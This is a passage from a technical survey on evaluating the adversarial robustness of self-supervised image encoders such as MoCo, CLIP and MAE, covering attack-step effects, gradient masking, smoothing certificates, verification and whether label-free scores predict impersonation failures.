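| AMDIM | 70.3% | 75.9% | 44.3% | 47.3% |
| PixPro | 67.9% | 71.2% | 37.6% | 38.1% |
| SimSiam | 65.9% | 70.4% | 28.1% | 30.3% |
| SimCLR v2 | 65.8% | 69.0% | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 52.7% | 55.6% | 27.4% | 27.9% |
| MoCo v2 | 52.1% | 55.0% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
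| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | 46.5% | 48.6% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The small steps probably explain this. After 10 steps, the average useful change is almost the same at both budgets (0.0095 and 0.0098), but the random start is twice as large at the 0.10 budget. The attack therefore has more noise to undo at that budget, with the same small steps. If this is right, the gap should shrink with more steps, and it does for every encoder between 10 and 50 steps.

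The fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 show no such reversal at 10 or 50 steps. For the version trained with targeted attacks, the larger budget lowered the 50-step figure from 62.8% to 59.7%. Random noise probably moves these embeddings less, so a noisier start barely weakens the attack.

A tester can prevent the reversal by starting the search at 0.10 from the image found at 0.05 and keeping the better of the two results. This makes the scores consistent with each other but doesn't show that either search came close to the best attack.

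### What 50 steps imply for overlaps

Petrov and Kwiatkowska reported overlap risk only for 10-step attacks, but they gave relative quantiles for both 10 and 50 steps. A pair's margin can't exceed the sum of its two relative quantiles minus 1, so if both attacks on a pair leave the published median share $\rho$ of the distance, the margin is at most $2\rho - 1$. The last column of the table gives this limit (own calculation).

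| Encoder | Overlap risk, 10 steps | Median margin, 10 steps | Relative quantile, 50 steps | Largest possible margin, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 91.8% | −16.5% | 20.5% | −59% |
| AMDIM | 34.3% | 2.7% | 44.3% | −11% |
| MAE | 19.8% | 11.1% | 33.7% | −33% |
| MoCo v3, fine-tuned on targeted attacks | 9.6% | 18.0% | 31.3% | −37% |
| MoCo v3, fine-tuned on untargeted attacks | 5.7% | 19.6% | 30.6% | −39% |
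| MoCo v3, fine-tuned on contrastive-loss attacks | 4.4% | 26.6% | 26.2% | −48% |
| MoCo v2, fine-tuned on targeted attacks | 0.0% | 61.5% | 62.8% | +26% |
| MoCo v2, fine-tuned on untargeted attacks | 0.0% | 67.5% | 64.8% | +30% |
| MoCo v2, fine-tuned on contrastive-loss attacks | 0.0% | 76.0% | 71.6% | +43% |

After 10 attack steps, fewer than one pair in ten overlaps for any fine-tuned version of MoCo v3. After 50 steps, a pair at the published median must overlap substantially. The order of the three versions also reverses, with the version that has the lowest overlap risk after 10 steps keeping the smallest share of the distance between a pair after 50.

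A negative upper limit on a pair's margin shows that the margin is negative, and a better attack would only lower the limit. If the limits are positive, fine-tuned MoCo v2 may keep its pairs apart, but the actual margins could still be negative.

This reasoning assumes that both attacks on a pair end at the median, which may not hold. Suppose that in nearly every pair one attack leaves 31% of the distance and the other leaves 90%. The median over all attacks could still be 31%, yet the limit for such a pair would be +21%, and the pair would not have to overlap. MoCo v3 therefore probably has a high overlap risk after 50 steps, but the medians don't prove it. Rerunning the overlap test with 50 steps would measure the risk directly, because the test records both distances for every pair.

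### When the gradient misleads the attack

More attack steps help only if the gradient gives the attack a useful direction. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) defines gradient masking as a wrong estimate of a model's gradient during an attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

An encoder might take one pixel value, round it to the nearest tenth and multiply the result by 3. An original value of 0.51 then has the embedding 1.5. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can raise the value to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and has the embedding 1.8. But the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the rounded value. U-PGD therefore stays at its random starting point. It finds the shift to 1.8 only if that point is above 0.55, which happens one time in ten.

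Masking also arises by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* attacked classifiers that read marks on voting ballots. Some were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero in floating-point arithmetic. Against another classifier, the attack did not become steadily more effective as its budget grew. A modified loss function solved the problem.

The 2022 encoders also show a budget reversal, which the small step size is enough to explain. Attacks on these encoders kept improving with every additional batch of steps, so the gradients carried information, and gradient masking is probably not the main cause.

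*Keep It Real* (2025) used a simple test for masking on a defence that compresses images before classifying them. It replaced the defence's gradient with random noise and ran the attack again. The attack did about equally well, which suggests that the original gradient had not helped it and that the defence's apparent robustness came from masking. The same test would work for U-PGD.

AutoAttack, a common standard for testing classifiers, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and one searches at random without gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers re-examined more than 50 defended models with it and found lower accuracy under attack in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. *Auto-ART* also notes that TRADES, a well-established adversarial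 training method, can produce masking under some training settings.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests that use unverified attack code or give competing attacks unequal amounts of computation. Its benchmark, AttackBench, runs attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also describes robustness scores as particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured and implemented. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that robustness to small bounded changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

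Most of this practice carries over to embeddings. A self-adjusting version of PGD can maximise embedding distance instead of a classification loss, and a random search needs only the distance, not its gradient. The tester can run an attack from several random starts, keep the strongest attack for each image, and add steps until the scores stop changing. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used only gradient-based attacks and suggested gradient-free ones as future work.

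### Randomized smoothing and the labelled probe

A better attack can find a larger displacement, but it can't rule out one that is larger still. A certificate sets an upper limit by proving that no input change up to a stated size has more than a stated effect.

Randomized smoothing is the usual way to certify large networks, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that it applies to any classifier without modification. The user makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies the copies and returns the most common class. If that class has probability $p$ under the noise, then after any change of Euclidean length $r$ it still has a probability of at least

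$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is 0.32.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied this to linear probes they trained on noisy ImageNet images. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed probe classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. At a radius of 0.935, adversarial fine-tuning tripled the certified accuracy of MoCo v2.

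The radius of 0.935 is close to the largest the procedure could certify with $\sigma = 0.25$, 100,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.001. If all the copies get the same class, the certified radius is about 0.953, and at 0.935 at most about one of the 100,000 copies may get a different class (own calculation). The tripling therefore concerns images for which the probe gives nearly every noisy copy the same class. The test used 200 images, and the tripling could come from 4 and 12 certified images or from 40 and 120.

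A Euclidean radius and a limit on each pixel value also cover different changes. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.05 gives a Euclidean length of 19.4, about 21 times the radius of 0.935. A change of length 0.935 spread evenly over the image alters each value by only 0.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale (own calculation). However, the certificate covers a change of 0.9 to a single value, which the budget of 0.05 forbids.

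The 2022 tables list the "average certified radius" beside the label-free measures, but it comes from the same labelled probe and so depends on labels. Among the standard ResNet-50 encoders, it ranges from 38.9% for the supervised ResNet-50 to 68.3% for AMDIM. It reaches 77.5% for one fine-tuned version of MoCo v2. Since a radius is a length, 77.5% presumably means 0.775.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe the figure as an average over correctly classified images, and the numbers support this. A linear probe on that version of MoCo v2 classifies 57.2% of clean images correctly. If misclassified images counted as zero, the average could not exceed about 0.55 (own calculation). A probe can therefore score well on this measure if it is very stable on the images it classifies correctly, however few those are.

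Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier's certificate bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class, but does not show that the predicted class is correct. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to decide where to search.

### Center smoothing

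*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) defines the smoothed output $\bar f(x)$ as the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the embeddings of noisy copies of $x$. It uses a ball because embeddings are rarely identical, so none would win the majority vote that can be used for a classifier's answers.

Suppose a ball of radius $R$ around $\bar f(x)$ contains more than half of the noisy embeddings not only for $x$ but also for every image $x'$ within Euclidean distance $r$ of it. Then $\bar f(x')$ is at most $2R$ from $\bar f(x)$:

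1. The smallest ball for $x'$ contains at least half of the noisy embeddings of $x'$, and the ball around $\bar f(x)$ contains more than half of them. Together that is more than the whole, so the balls share a point.
2. The radius of the smallest ball for $x'$ is at most $R$, because the ball around $\bar f(x)$ would also qualify.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the centres is at most the sum of the two radii, which is at most $2R$.

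The user estimates all this from samples. The standard version embeds 10,000 noisy copies of the input and takes as the centre the embedding with the smallest median distance to the others. It then embeds a million fresh noisy copies and sets the radius $\hat R$ to a high quantile of their distances from the centre. The formula from randomized smoothing determines the quantile, so that the ball of radius $\hat R$ around the centre still holds more than half of the embeddings after any change of length $r$ to the input. Because the centre is approximate, the guaranteed bound is $3\hat R$ instead of $2R$, and it holds with 99% probability. For squared distances the factor is 10 instead of 3, because they satisfy only a weaker form of the triangle inequality.

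If the bound is smaller than half the distance to the nearest other embedding, the half-distance condition also rules out breakaway for every change of length up to $r$. The reference embeddings must also come from the smoothed encoder.

The guarantee holds only for the smoothed encoder, which has to embed thousands of noisy copies of every picture. Embedding each picture once with a downloaded MoCo v2 gives no such protection. Kumar and Goldstein report that smoothing takes one to three minutes per input on a single graphics card of the time, which would be 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 images (own calculation). Their experiments covered face detection, image generation and image reconstruction. For face detection, they could guarantee that the box around a face would overlap its original position by at least 80%.

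The size of the change is limited too. With a million samples and the standard settings, the required quantile exceeds 100% once $r$ is more than about 2.8 times $\sigma$. On a 224-by-224 image, the whole budget of 0.05 has a Euclidean length of 19.4. Covering it would take noise with a standard deviation of about 7 on pixel values between 0 and 1 (own calculation), which would obscure most of the picture.

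Petrov and Kwiatkowska added center smoothing because gradient masking can make U-PGD results misleading. They used $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 copies for each certificate, and expressed the certified radii as universal quantiles. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the radii for both MoCo v2 and MoCo v3, which means their smoothed embeddings became more stable. The figure captions list PASS as the source of the images, but the appendix lists 200 ImageNet test images.

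Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify cosine similarity instead. They scale every embedding to length 1 and average the embeddings of noisy copies to get a smoothed encoder $\hat f$. Let $c$ be the average cosine between the noisy embeddings and the clean one, and let $S = (1+c)/2$. For any change of Euclidean length up to $r$, provided that $\Phi^{-1}(S) > r/\sigma$,

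$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'), f(x)\big) \ge 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

If $c = 0.8$, then $S = 0.9$, and a change of length $\sigma/2$ leaves a cosine of at least 0.57. The cosine stays above 0.5 for changes of up to about $0.61\sigma$. Whether 0.5 is reassuring depends on the encoder, since in some encoders unrelated pictures have a higher cosine.

The bound is useful only if the encoder tolerates noise, and ordinary encoders tolerate it poorly. Xia and colleagues therefore put a small denoising network before the frozen encoder and a correcting network after it, and train both without labels. They tested the method on current image-and-text encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) also smooths an encoder. Smoothing limits how fast the embeddings can change, and the paper uses this limit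 to certify the predictions of a classifier built on the encoder.

### RVCL

Smoothing certifies a smoothed version of the encoder against input changes of limited Euclidean size, and its guarantee holds with high probability. RVCL, the method from *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, certifies the original encoder with certainty when there is a limit on how much each pixel can change.

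RVCL takes an image $x$ and another image $x'$, and asks how large the budget can be before some permitted version $\tilde x$ of $x$ becomes at least as similar to $x'$ as to $x$. It uses cosine similarity. With $u$ and $u'$ for the clean embeddings of $x$ and $x'$ scaled to length 1, the version is safe when

$$(u - u') \cdot f(\tilde x) > 0.$$

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so it acts like one more linear layer on top of the encoder. Existing programs for verifying classifiers can therefore compute a lower bound for it, meaning a value that the sum can't fall below. One of them, CROWN, handles networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It encloses each unit's output between two straight lines and works through the layers to find the bound. If the bound is positive, no permitted version fails.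 A binary search over budgets then gives the certified radius, which is never larger than the true radius.

Unlike breakaway risk, RVCL covers every permitted change, including shorter movements that lead straight towards $x'$.

Certificates take time to compute and can be loose. For one CIFAR-10 image and five other images, CROWN took 3.7 seconds on average, and a tighter verifier, β-CROWN, took 922 seconds. In a test with 100 pairs of handwritten digits and a budget of 0.3, an attack on one encoder failed every time. β-CROWN proved 85 of the pairs safe, while CROWN proved only 3. For the pairs that neither verifier proved safe, it is unknown whether a better attack would succeed.

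All the encoders in these tests were small, with two to four convolutional layers. On one trained with attacked images, about 90% of 500 CIFAR-10 images had an average certified radius between 0.044 and 0.093, a range that includes the 2022 budget of 0.05. Each value is an average over 20 other images, so it does not guarantee robustness against the most similar one. A ResNet-50 has far more layers, and its usual input has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image. Cullen and colleagues consider this kind of verification infeasible for complex networks and high-dimensional data. Wang and Liu (2023) later added a probabilistic version in *RVCL*.

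Their original paper also claims a link between the encoder's radius and that of a linear classifier trained on its embeddings. The argument uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest or smallest of many random values behaves:

1. Take the distances from $x$ to $K$ other images, each defined as half of one minus the cosine similarity. The smallest of them is the margin of $x$.
2. The minimum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, can follow only three families of distributions. Since these distances can't be negative, the negative of the margin follows the reverse Weibull family.
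3. This gives a probability that an altered image still counts as a version of $x$, where $a$ and $s$ are fitted to the smallest distances:

$$\Psi(\tilde x) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{1 - \cos(f(\tilde x), f(x))}{s}\right)^{a}\right].$$

4. The encoder's radius for a pair involves one other image, while the classifier has to separate $x$ from all $K$. The probability for the encoder is therefore at least as high as for the classifier.
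5. A higher probability corresponds to a larger radius, so the encoder's radius is an upper limit on the classifier's.

The last step has a gap because the formula that turns probabilities into radii gives only a minimum for each radius, and a larger minimum does not imply a larger radius. The theorem also assumes that $x$ is the only training example of its class and that all the other images belong to the opposite class. In an ordinary task, $x$ and $x'$ may both show dogs. An attack that makes the encoder mistake one for the other exceeds the encoder's radius for the pair, but the classifier's answer may stay correct.

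In the experiments, the encoder's average certified radius was larger than the classifier's, and about ten times as large on CIFAR-10. Both radii grew when the encoder had been trained against stronger attacks. Even if the limit holds, then, a classifier can fail at a budget much smaller than its encoder's radius.

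## Whether label-free scores predict failures on real tasks

An attack on an encoder harms a classifier only if it moves embeddings far enough, and in the right direction, to change the classifier's answers. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved two theorems about how far embeddings must move to affect a linear probe. One bounds how much the probe's loss can rise, and the other gives a condition under which an attack cannot change a given prediction. Both theorems hold regardless of how the encoder was trained.

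### A limit on the rise in loss

Let $\Delta(x)$ be the largest displacement that any permitted change can cause:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \|f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\|_2.$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Write $\ell(x_i)$ for the loss on a clean image and $\ell_{\text{adv}}(x_i)$ for the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. For a probe with class weights $w_c$ and $n$ labelled images,

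$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_{\text{adv}}(x_i) - \ell(x_i)\big] \;\le\; 2\,\max_c \|w_c\|_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta(x_i).$$

The proof is short:

1. An attack changes the score for class $c$ by at most $\|w_c\|_2\,\Delta(x)$.
2. If no score changes by more than $s$, the cross-entropy changes by at most $2s$. The correct class's score contributes up to $s$, and the term that turns scores into probabilities contributes up to another $s$.
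3. Averaging over the images gives the bound.

If the longest weight vector has length 2 and the average displacement is 0.5, the average loss can rise by at most 2. Other losses, including some for regression, have bounds of the same form with a different constant and a different measure of the weights.

The formula covers the images the tester measured. For new images from the same source, the theorem adds a term for sampling error. If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, this term is about $0.04M$ for 1,000 images and 95% confidence (own calculation).

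### When a prediction is safe

Suppose the probe gives image $x$ the class $y$, and let $\gamma_j$ be the lead of $y$ over another class $j$ in the scores. No permitted change can alter the prediction if

$$\Delta(x) < \min_{j \ne y} \frac{\gamma_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|_2}.$$

The right-hand side is a normalised class margin, the distance from the embedding to the nearest point where another class would tie. The condition is the same as the one for certain impersonation in the first section, with the image's own clean embedding in place of the target's. If the lead is 3 and the two weight vectors differ by 1.5, the margin is 2. An attack that can move the embedding by at most 1.8 therefore cannot change the predicted class, but one that can move it by 2.5 might, depending on the direction.

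### Distances between images and distances to a boundary

Both theorems use absolute displacement, but scale is not a problem because the probe's weights compensate for it. Neither theorem uses breakaway risk, nearest-neighbour accuracy, overlap risk or adversarial margin, and an invented encoder shows that those four scores alone cannot give a similar guarantee.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. The first is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. The second describes the background and differs by at least 10 between any two pictures. An attack can change the first coordinate by up to 1 and cannot change the second. The encoder then has excellent label-free scores:

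- An attacked embedding moves by at most 1, while every other picture is at least 10 away. Breakaway risk is 0% and nearest-neighbour accuracy is 100%.
- For a cat at $(0, 0)$ and a dog at $(1, 10)$, the altered cat is at $(1, 0)$ and the altered dog at $(0, 10)$. The distances from the clean cat are 10 to the altered dog and 1 to the altered cat, so the pair doesn't overlap and its margin is about 0.90.

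A probe that separates cats from dogs at 0.5 on the first coordinate classifies every clean picture correctly, but every impersonation attack succeeds. The label-free scores are based on how far an attack moves a representation relative to the distance between pictures, and nearly all of that distance here comes from the background. The safety condition correctly gives no guarantee, because it depends on the size of the movement relative to the distance to the class boundary, which is 0.5.

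The encoder can also have poor label-free scores even when the probe never makes a mistake. This would happen if an attack could change only the background coordinate, and change it freely.

### How tight the theorems are

Nern and colleagues tested the theorems on two encoders that other researchers had trained on labelled, attacked images. One was trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and the other on ImageNet. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 1/255 for ImageNet. The tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (natural and urban scenes). We calculated the bounds in the table from the published displacements and weights.

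| Encoder and task | Average displacement | Rise in loss | Bound on the rise | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Images meeting the safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19.4 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 59.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
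| ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.40 | 212.8 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The bound held every time, but it was about 12 to 55 times the observed rise (own calculation). It assumes that every displacement points in the worst direction for the probe's longest weight vector, but the change that moves an embedding farthest is usually not the one that raises the loss most.

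Such a loose bound can rank encoders in the wrong order. On Intel Image, the bound is higher for the ImageNet encoder than for the CIFAR-100 encoder, but the loss rose less than a third as much with the ImageNet encoder. Penalising large weights during the probe's training lowered the bounds and, in most cases, the rise in loss. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, the penalty reduced the rise from 0.74 to 0.46. The bounds were still about 9 to 47 times the observed rises (own calculation).

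All the images that met the safety condition kept their class under attack, but so did many that didn't meet it. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, 13.4% of images met the condition, while the probe classified 42.2% correctly under attack.

The displacements in these tests came from a 20-step PGD attack, so either formula gives only an estimate when applied to them. A guarantee requires a certified upper limit on the displacement.

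### Predicting transfer to a new task

Measuring displacement doesn't require labels, so a tester can do it on images from a new task before training a probe. Nern and colleagues call the average displacement the adversarial sensitivity score and propose comparing the score on the new images with the score on the encoder's training images. If both scores are similarly small, robustness will probably carry over to a linear probe.

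For the ImageNet encoder, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, where the probe kept most of its accuracy. It was 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where the probe lost nearly all its accuracy. The CIFAR-100 encoder scored between 0.98 and 2.11 on all three tasks and kept a substantial part of its accuracy on each. The score was therefore a useful warning when new images were very unlike the training images, but the evidence comes from only two encoders and three tasks.

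Smaller shifts had smaller effects in the same direction. Blurring CIFAR-100 with increasing strength raised the score from 0.84 to 1.20 and lowered the probe's accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 35.5%. Part of the ImageNet encoder's poor robustness on CIFAR-10 came from enlarging the images to 256 by 256 pixels. Enlarging them to only 64 by 64 lowered the score from 15.7 to 8.2 and raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 48%, though clean accuracy fell from 92% to 64%.

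A score computed from images alone is the same for every task that uses those images, so it cannot predict differences between those tasks. Nern and colleagues trained a small encoder on drawings of simple shapes and used its embeddings to predict each shape's size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The average displacement was 23.8 for all four tasks, but the rise in error, divided by the size of the probe's weights, ranged from 1.20 for orientation to 3.32 for size.

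The score was also no longer predictive when the user fine-tuned the whole encoder, because fine-tuning changes the displacements. On CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 encoder kept 42.2% accuracy under attack with a linear probe but only 3.9% after full fine-tuning. On Fashion-MNIST, the ImageNet encoder's accuracy under attack rose from 0% with a probe to 63.5% after fine-tuning, so a high score may be a reason to fine-tune.

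### Cats that pass for dogs

Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared their measures with actual failures by running impersonation attacks on Asirra, a set of 25,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. For each encoder, they kept the photographs that its linear probe classified correctly and paired each cat with a dog. They then used targeted U-PGD to move each photograph's embedding towards that of the other in its pair, without using the probe. The impersonation rate is the share of attacked photographs that the probe assigned to the target's class, averaged over cat-to-dog and dog-to-cat attacks.

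Because the probes make different mistakes, each encoder's rate is computed on a somewhat different set of photographs. The appendix gives the budget and step size used for its example pictures, but not those used to compute the rates.

The table shows the results for MoCo v2, MoCo v3 and their adversarially fine-tuned versions.

| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Impersonation, 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
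|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 0.254% | 91.8% | 34.2% | 62.8% | 76.4% |
| fine-tuned on targeted attacks | 0.049% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| fine-tuned on untargeted attacks | 0.001% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 56.3% | 71.8% |
| fine-tuned on contrastive-loss attacks | 0.000% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 54.6% | 71.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 0.230% | 62.8% | 21.0% | 52.4% | 90.2% |
| fine-tuned on targeted attacks | 0.406% | 9.6% | 38.3% | 77.5% | 95.6% |
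| fine-tuned on untargeted attacks | 0.401% | 5.7% | 29.7% | 75.1% | 95.4% |
| fine-tuned on contrastive-loss attacks | 0.285% | 4.4% | 22.7% | 76.0% | 95.4% |

For MoCo v2, fine-tuning improved all four label-free measures. It also roughly halved the impersonation rate, but only for the shortest attack, which had three steps (according to the table; the main text gives five). This is the "2-fold decrease" in the paper's abstract. The improvement was 3 to 8 percentage points after 10 steps and at most 5 after 50.

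The changes needed to fool standard MoCo v2 look like noise, while those needed to fool the fine-tuned versions sometimes resemble features of the target animal. This difference helps if a person checks the pictures, but not if the system is fully automatic.

The fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 had no overlaps in 1,000 pairs after 10 steps, yet more than half of the impersonations succeeded in 10 steps. The invented encoder with a background coordinate shows how this is possible. Overlap requires an attack to cover a large part of the distance between two pictures, but a probe's answer can change after a much smaller movement if it crosses the class boundary. Overlap risk was also measured on random PASS pairs, while the impersonations used cats and dogs, which are fairly similar animals in similar settings. If the impersonation rates used steps of 0.01, like the example pictures, those attacks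 could also move each pixel value ten times as far per step.

### MoCo v3 and the wrong prediction

For MoCo v3, choosing an encoder by overlap risk would have meant picking a version that was easier to fool. Fine-tuning cut overlap risk to below 10% and improved the adversarial margin, but the 10-step impersonation rate rose from 52.4% to between 75.1% and 77.5%. Breakaway risk would have been a better guide because it also rose, from 0.230% to between 0.285% and 0.406%. Nearest-neighbour accuracy stayed at 0%, so it did not reflect the change.

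The distance left after a targeted attack was also misleading. After 10 steps, the median attack on standard MoCo v3 had 63.2% of the distance left to cover, compared with 77.3% to 82.3% for the fine-tuned versions. Attacks on the fine-tuned versions covered less of the distance but fooled the probe more often.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low and the fine-tuning less aggressive than for MoCo v2, although they had already raised the rate to ten times the one used in MoCo v3's original training. A low rate could explain why the encoder improved little, but not why it became easier to fool. The large fall in overlap risk also shows that fine-tuning changed the encoder considerably.

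The safety condition suggests another explanation, that fine-tuning may have reduced the class margins more than it reduced the displacements. The small drop in clean accuracy, from 68.6% to between 65.3% and 67.9%, doesn't rule this out, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, not on how much higher it scores. Computing the probes' normalised margins before and after fine-tuning would test this explanation. It would require access to the probes but no new training.

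The fine-tuning and most of the label-free tests used closely related attacks. Training an encoder to withstand U-PGD can improve its scores under U-PGD without protecting the features that a particular classifier uses. The gains in overlap risk and adversarial margin are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same values would be for an encoder trained another way.

### Ranking the standard encoders

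Fine-tuned versions of one encoder are a special case, so we should also check whether the measures rank different encoders correctly. The table lists the seven standard ResNet-50 encoders in order of overlap risk.

| Encoder | Overlap risk | Impersonation, 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDIM | 34.3% | 23.2% | 71.9% | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| PixPro | 39.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
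| SimSiam | 40.7% | 21.0% | 52.4% | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| SimCLR v2 | 45.6% | 40.0% | 74.5% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 91.8% | 34.2% | 62.8% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 92.5% | 41.5% | 76.5% | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | 93.5% | 48.7% | 75.5% | 83.9% | 85.6% |

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the encoders in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlation between overlap risk and the impersonation rate is 0.54 at both 3 and 10 steps, −0.14 at 30 and −0.32 at 50 (own calculation). None of these values is reliable, because with only seven encoders a correlation would have to exceed about 0.79 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level.

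AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk of the seven encoders but the highest impersonation rate after 50 steps, while MoCo v2 has the lowest 50-step rate despite an overlap risk above 90%. Breakaway risk is no better a predictor, with correlations of −0.29 at 10 steps and −0.11 at 50 (own calculation).

The distances left after 50 steps do not predict the 50-step impersonation rates either, so the short attacks behind overlap risk do not seem to explain its poor predictions. The correlation between distance and impersonation rate is 0.68 (own calculation), whereas it would be negative if encoders that keep attacks far from their targets were harder to fool. For example, AMDIM keeps 44.3% of the distance and has an impersonation rate of 91.0%, while MoCo v2 keeps 20.5% and has a rate of 76.4%.

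The results for MAE support overlap risk as a predictor of impersonation only for short attacks. MAE has the lowest overlap risk of the standard encoders and the lowest impersonation rates at 3 and 10 steps, 12.5% and 43.2%. At 50 steps its rate is 83.9%, higher than those of MoCo v2 and SimSiam. An attacker can run as many steps as they like on a public encoder, so the long attacks are a better measure of the threat.

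### Similarity to a target and recognition by another model

CLIP and similar encoders place pictures and captions in one embedding space, so an attacker can change a picture to bring its embedding closer to that of a target text, such as an object's name. Researchers often report the resulting similarity as evidence that the attack worked. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) tested whether this similarity predicts that a separate model will recognise the target in the picture.

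They attacked standard CLIP, four adversarially fine-tuned versions of it, and SigLIP, a similar encoder with a different training loss. They used 300 image-target pairs for each combination of encoder and attack budget. The judge was a supervised ResNet-50 that was not used in the attack. For each attacked image, they measured how much the attack raised the judge's score for the target relative to its other classes, then subtracted the average rise for 16 other random targets. The subtraction corrects for attacks that disturb the judge's scores without favouring the target. Blending each image equally with a real picture of the target gave a reference level of 5.37.

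The table shows the results at the largest budget, 64/255.

| Encoder | Similarity to target after attack | Evidence for target in the judge | Target among the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |

Standard CLIP gave attacked pictures the highest similarity to their targets, but the judge hardly ever recognised those targets. Across the six encoders, the rank correlation between average similarity and average evidence was 0.03. Within each adversarially fine-tuned encoder, pictures that gained more similarity tended to produce more evidence, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.51, but within standard CLIP there was almost no relation.

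A stronger attack did not close the gap. On a separate exploratory set of pictures, with 100 steps of PGD on standard CLIP at 64/255, similarity rose from 0.49 to 0.63 and the evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

Part of the failure across encoders was predictable, because Yang and Zhou compared raw cosines without a baseline from clean pairs. Unlike the 2022 probe, their judge does not use the attacked encoder, so they also measured something other than impersonation. The low evidence for standard CLIP therefore means that the change to the picture exploits features that other models do not share, not that a classifier built on CLIP is safe. An attack on the fine-tuned versions has to add something more like the real target, which is consistent with the animal features that appeared in the attacked pictures for MoCo v2.

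### Chest X-rays

In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four frozen encoders on medical images. All four had learned to predict the embeddings of hidden image regions, three from medical images and the fourth, I-JEPA, from ordinary photographs. A small network on top of each encoder predicted 14 diseases. For each attack or distortion, they recorded the cosine similarity between clean and altered embeddings and the AUROC, the probability that an image with a disease gets a higher score than one without it (0.5 for guessing).

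For some changes, cosine similarity and AUROC moved together. Strong random noise reduced I-JEPA's cosine similarity to 0.33 and its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.54, while both measures stayed nearly constant for the three medical encoders.

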